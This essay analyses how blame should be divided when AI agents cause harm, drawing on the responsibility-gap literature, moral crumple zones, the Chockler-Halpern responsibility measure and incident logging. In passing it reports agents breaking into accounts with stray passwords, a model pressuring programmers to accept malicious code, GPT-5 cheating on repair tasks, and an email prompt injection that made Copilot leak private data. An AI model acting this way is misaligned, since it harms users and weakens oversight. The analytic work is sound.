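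A machine that learns doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator system that continually adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a large loss. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. It also learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be held responsible for the delay, and calls this a responsibility gap.

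In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, and considers who could be tried for it. The programmers are to blame if they were careless, but not if they had warned the buyers of this risk or if the weapon's choices reflect what it has learned since they built it. The commanding officer took a risk by using the weapon, as with long-range artillery, but blaming the officer becomes unfair once the weapon really chooses its own targets. Blaming the machine makes sense only if it can be punished, which requires that it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because in a just war someone must be able to answer for each death.

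Everyone in the password case can offer a version of this. The worker was asleep, the harness designer had never heard of the shared folder, and the developer hadn't trained the model to use this particular password. But they were ignorant only of this one login, and the designer could have known roughly how often such logins would happen. On the invented figures used earlier, the designer should expect about 63 exploits a year and could prevent about 54 of them with a cap. Matthias rejects statistical knowledge as an answer, because knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best doesn't guarantee against errors. That is true, but the designer still has a good deal of knowledge and control, even if nobody can tell which jobs the 54 will come from.

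Matthias's argument is also strongest for machines that keep learning after sale. Developers usually fix a language model's internal settings before release, so they can test the same model that customers will run, although its notes and surroundings still change. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) point out in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that Sparrow's problem arises only for a machine that chooses its own ends and can't suffer. The office worker's agent, by contrast, chose a bad means to an end the worker had given it.

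Sparrow accepts that blaming careless designers is fair, and in most of the 2026 incidents, someone could have taken precautions. So for agent loops, the responsibility gap covers only the accidents that remain after everyone has taken reasonable care. On the same figures, those accidents account for less than 2% of the harm expected without any precautions. Matthias notes that society already blames nobody for some accidents and spreads the cost through insurance and taxes. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further, arguing that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap, and that any gap they do create may not be a problem.

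### Accepting responsibility in advance

Someone could also volunteer to take whatever responsibility remains unassigned. Under Champagne and Tonkens' "blank check" proposal, a person of high standing publicly accepts responsibility for whatever the machine does, including acts the person had no other part in. The prestige of the office is the reward for taking this risk. Champagne and Tonkens admit that this resembles scapegoating, except that the person has agreed to it.

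The proposal suits companies that run powerful agents. A named executive could sign for each hacking test before it starts, giving them a personal reason to ask whether the tasks have solutions and whether the agents can stop. Anthropic promised in July to act as if it alone were responsible, but it did so after the harm, and the promise covered only the repairs.

An executive who signs an agreement to take responsibility for an AI agent can apologise, pay or resign if it causes harm. But if nobody could have prevented the accident, it still isn't the executive's fault. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow's objection that officers would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". Consent makes that fairer to the officer, but it doesn't make the officer guilty of wrongdoing.

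The consent also has to be informed, which rules out the office worker. Terms of service might make the user responsible for everything an agent does, but a worker who clicks "accept" gains no standing in return. The worker also probably doesn't know that the harness overrides the model's reports, which an executive at the company that built the harness can find out.

### What "the model did it" can mean

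"The model did it" may mean only that the model was a cause of the harm, which is true if the harm would probably not have happened had the model behaved differently. Researchers can test this by giving another model the same transcript or scenario, as Anthropic and AISI did. A jammed valve can be a cause in the same sense, and Sparrow accepts that machines can cause death.

People sometimes say a model is to blame as a reason to retrain it. That reason holds only if the model tends to behave this way and training can change the tendency, whether or not the model deserves anything. Champagne and Tonkens object that reprogramming a robot after an atrocity leaves nobody answering for the atrocity itself. Similarly, a safer successor to Mythos 5 does nothing for the programmers whom Mythos 5 pressured to accept malicious code.

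Moral blame requires much more. Matthias mentions two accounts of it, one on which responsible people should be able to explain their beliefs and intentions when asked, and another on which they are fitting targets for reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Models readily produce explanations, but these are a poor guide to why they acted. Models do sometimes seem to know that they are doing harm. In AISI's reruns, for instance, Mythos 5 continued an attack that it usually called harmful when asked. A person who did that would plainly be to blame, but the model's answers weren't stable, so it is hard to say that it held a settled belief and acted against it.

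Sparrow's condition is even harder to meet. A developer can delete a model or restrict its access, but Sparrow counts this as punishment only if the model suffers from it, and nobody has shown that current models can suffer. Champagne and Tonkens argue that fining a company works, even though the company feels nothing, because the fine hurts the people behind it. Withdrawing a model from sale works the same way, by costing its developer money, so in practice punishing a model means penalising the people who made it.

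Human cases suggest that even if a future model could deserve blame, other people could still be to blame as well. In the *Dorset Yacht* case, young offenders chose to take a yacht, but the officers who had gone to bed were still careless. Sparrow disagrees, because he thinks nobody else can be responsible for the acts of an autonomous agent. Compensation is a fixed sum, so a larger share for one party means a smaller share for the others. Blame isn't a fixed sum, so the harness designer would be just as careless if the model were also to blame.

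### The nearest human

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but the control room's design had contributed to their mistake, and managers had ignored weeks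 of trouble with a clogged pipe. She sees the same danger of too much blame falling on the safety driver of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

The office worker is in a similar position. The worker's instruction is the most visible part of the run, while the restart rule and the open folder are out of sight. The worker also had no equivalent of a water gauge, because the harness didn't pass on the model's reports that the account lacked access.

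Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who were present and acted last, the worker wrote the prompt and then went to bed. Critics will therefore look for fault in the prompt's wording, and once they know what went wrong, they can always find a clause that would have prevented it. Approval prompts could make the worker the last person to act, as the operators were. Someone who has approved eighty commands in an evening, with little idea what each one does, is easy to blame if the next one causes harm. Harness designers should therefore require approval only for the few actions that could do real harm, and describe those actions in plain terms.

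Elish's idea is not an excuse for every prompt author. AISI wrote the prompt for its hacking test, ran the harness and switched off the filters, so it had the control that the operators Elish describes lacked. Bird is somewhere between AISI and those operators, because he set up his own agent but didn't ask it to cancel anyone's booking.

### Whom users blame

There is little direct evidence on how the public divides blame when an AI agent causes harm. The nearest study, *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), concerns manipulative chatbots. The researchers interviewed 34 people about 11 short scenarios. In each one, they asked participants to compare a manipulative reply with a neutral one and to say who was responsible for the manipulation.

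When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight the model and two the user, while two blamed nobody. When a chatbot listed academic references that were probably invented, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. When a chatbot flattered the user excessively, six blamed the user, in one case for "blindly" trusting the chatbot.

Shi and colleagues found that people tended to blame the company when they saw the manipulation as deliberate design. They more often blamed the model or the user when the manipulation seemed normal or they didn't notice it. A fake licence, for example, looks more deliberate than an invented reference, which looks more like a glitch. If the same holds for agents, harness designers may escape blame because few users know that a restart rule exists.

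However, this is weak evidence about agent loops. The sample was small, young and unrepresentative, the participants had lost nothing themselves, and the difference between 13 and 11 could easily be due to chance. The study also grouped companies and developers together, so it can't show how people would divide blame between a harness designer and a model developer. And it measures opinion, which may affect juries and customers but doesn't settle who is responsible. Shi and colleagues think accountability should rest with human organisations, regardless of what their participants said about the model.

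### A measure of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a more exact way to compare causes. They begin with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote helped. Their measure counts how far each vote was from being decisive:

```
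degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)
```

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this factor. In the 6–5 election k is 0, so each winning vote scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one more could change the result, so each vote scores 1/6. A factor that isn't a cause scores 0.

For agent loops the measure gives results like these:

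| What led to the break-in | Scores |
|---|---|
| An impossible task, a missing exit, an open network and a reckless model, all necessary | 1 each |
| Two stray passwords, either of which was enough | 1/2 each |
| A reckless model, plus either of two stray passwords | Model 1, each password 1/2 |

The January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 resembles the first row, with the failed abort command as the missing exit. Changing any one of the four factors would probably have prevented it. The four scores add up to 4, so they aren't percentages. Splitting a bill still requires a separate rule, such as the legal one of dividing by fault.

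The second row shows an advantage of Chockler and Halpern's definition over the but-for test. The but-for test would find that neither password was a cause, since the agent could have used the other one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) makes the same point about a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could have started. By Chockler and Halpern's definition, the lightning and the match are both causes.

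But the scores depend on how someone describes the case. If ten colleagues each leave a usable password in the shared folder, each password scores 1/10. The designer's decision to leave the folder open scores 1, because closing it would have put all ten out of reach. A lawyer for the designer would list the passwords separately, while a lawyer for the supplier would focus on the open folder. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* accepts that many disputes about causes are disputes about which model of the events to use, and that the mathematics can't settle them.

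The measure also assumes that we know what would have happened under different conditions, but with agents we usually know only rates. In ImpossibleBench, an option to abort prevented about 83% of GPT-5's cheating on software repairs. If GPT-5 cheats in a run without that option, and we can't tell whether the option would have prevented it, the best estimate of the missing option's responsibility is 0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 0, or 0.83.

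*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure captures how people allocate responsibility, though only qualitatively. This gives some support for its ranking of causes, but not for the exact fractions.

### From responsibility to blame

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, because a person can cause harm without having any reason to expect it. In one of their examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

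A party's degree of blame is the average of its degrees of responsibility in the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by how probable it thought each one was. Suppose a harness designer leaves out an exit, and thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent will get stuck in a way that makes the omission decisive. The designer's degree of responsibility is 1 if that happens and 0 otherwise, so the degree of blame is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0, or 0.3. Now suppose that in two thirds of the cases where the agent gets stuck, a second fault would have been enough to cause the harm by itself. The designer's degree of responsibility in those cases is only 1/2, and the degree of blame falls to 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.2.

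A designer who never considered that an agent might get stuck would score 0 for blame, which seems too generous. Chockler and Halpern address this with the example of a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its side effects. The doctor's blame is 0 if judged by what the doctor actually believed, but high if judged by what the doctor should have known from the medical literature. They leave it to courts to decide which beliefs count. After the incidents published in 2026, professionals who build harnesses should be judged by what someone who had read about those incidents would believe.

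The measure also covers only one outcome at a time, so it understates the blame of anyone who repeatedly takes the same small risk. On the earlier figures, a missing cap is decisive in about 0.54% of jobs, so the designer's degree of blame for any one job is only 0.0054. Over 10,000 jobs, the missing cap accounts for the 54 preventable exploits.

### What the numbers leave out

Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. Both matter a great deal here, and so does duty.

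The supplier who put the sales report online scores 1, because without the report there would have been no login, even though the supplier had every right to put it there. The score also ignores the burden of prevention. Leaving out a cap that would cost ten cents a job scores the same as failing to cut the agent off from the internet, even if the agent can't do its work without internet access. Intent affects the score only through what a person expects. Someone who hopes an agent will steal a password, but thinks it unlikely, scores lower than a worried designer who thinks it quite likely and is trying to prevent it.

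So the measure is useful early in an investigation, to make sure nobody overlooks a cause or treats one as the only cause. Investigators need another way to judge whether any of the causes was also wrongdoing.

### Dividing responsibility by intention

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* divides responsibility mainly by intention. It separates the work that shapes an AI system's behavior into five layers: choosing what the system optimises for, training it, deploying it, prompting it, and monitoring it afterwards. For each party that made deliberate choices at these layers, an investigator asks whether the conduct is attributable to that party, whether the conduct caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility the party should bear. The more specifically a party intended the output, the larger its share. A party that didn't intend the output is still responsible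 for what it knew or should have known.

In the password case, the developer's choices make up the first two layers. The restart rule and the open folder belong to deployment, and the worker's six words belong to prompting. The last layer seems to have been empty, since nobody was watching the run.

This account supplies some of what Chockler and Halpern leave out. It can be used to distinguish the worker who wanted a report from one who wanted a stolen password, and it makes a known risk a reason for more care. On this account, there is also no responsibility gap, because the chain of human choices would break only if a system could replace its own objectives with ones that no human had given it.

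That goes a little too far, because an unbroken chain shows that people made choices but not that any of them was wrong, and the worker's was fairly innocent. The account also has no unit for comparing intentions, so two reasonable people could trace the same layers and still disagree about whether the designer's share is 40% or 80%. Its proposal for cases where nobody can prove the shares is to borrow from pollution law, under which each contributor pays a share and has the burden of showing that it should pay less.

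Its treatment of the Hugging Face attack shows that dividing blame correctly depends on getting the facts right. It describes an operator that disabled the safety controls and gave a model only the task of scoring well. According to Wijk and colleagues, however, the instructions also restricted each agent to one flaw, and the agents understood the restriction. If so, much of the fault shifts from the wording of the task to training and deployment, though OpenAI's total share stays the same because it filled every role.

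### The records an investigator needs

All of these methods require a record of the run. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an incident into three groups: how people built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and errors in how the agent handled information or made decisions. The paper stresses that the last group describes behavior and doesn't assume a human-like mind. These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the other two groups, so an inquiry also has to examine those causes.

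Their list of records can be arranged by the party whose part each would help to establish:

| Whose part | Records |
|---|---|
| Prompt author | The user's exact words, kept separate from the system prompt |
| Harness designer | Inputs and outputs of each part of the harness, which would show every restart; changes to its code; the tools and logins it gave the agent |
| Model developer | The exact model version and settings; training documents and change logs; access for rerunning the incident |
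| Model | Its reasoning, tool calls and replies, with times |
| Tool suppliers | The tool's version, instructions and errors, and its state before and after the agent used it |

Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its actions. An investigator should therefore check that reasoning against the tool calls and, if possible, rerun the incident with the same model version.

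Public reports rarely include enough detail to divide the blame. In 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the published accounts lacked the details needed to explain why the assistant complied. It may have failed to distinguish the email's instructions from the user's, or it may have detected that they were malicious and followed them anyway. The first would suggest that the harness needs to label inputs better, and the second that the model needs better training.

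Full logs contain personal and commercial secrets, so Ezell and colleagues propose putting redacted versions in incident reports and keeping the complete ones for investigators. How long companies keep logs matters just as much. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange for no storage. Anthropic could study its January break-in about seven months later because it still had the transcript of its own test. If a customer's agent had done the same unnoticed, a developer with a 30-day limit would have deleted its copy by the end of February. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for longer when an agent can use people's accounts, as the office worker's agent could.
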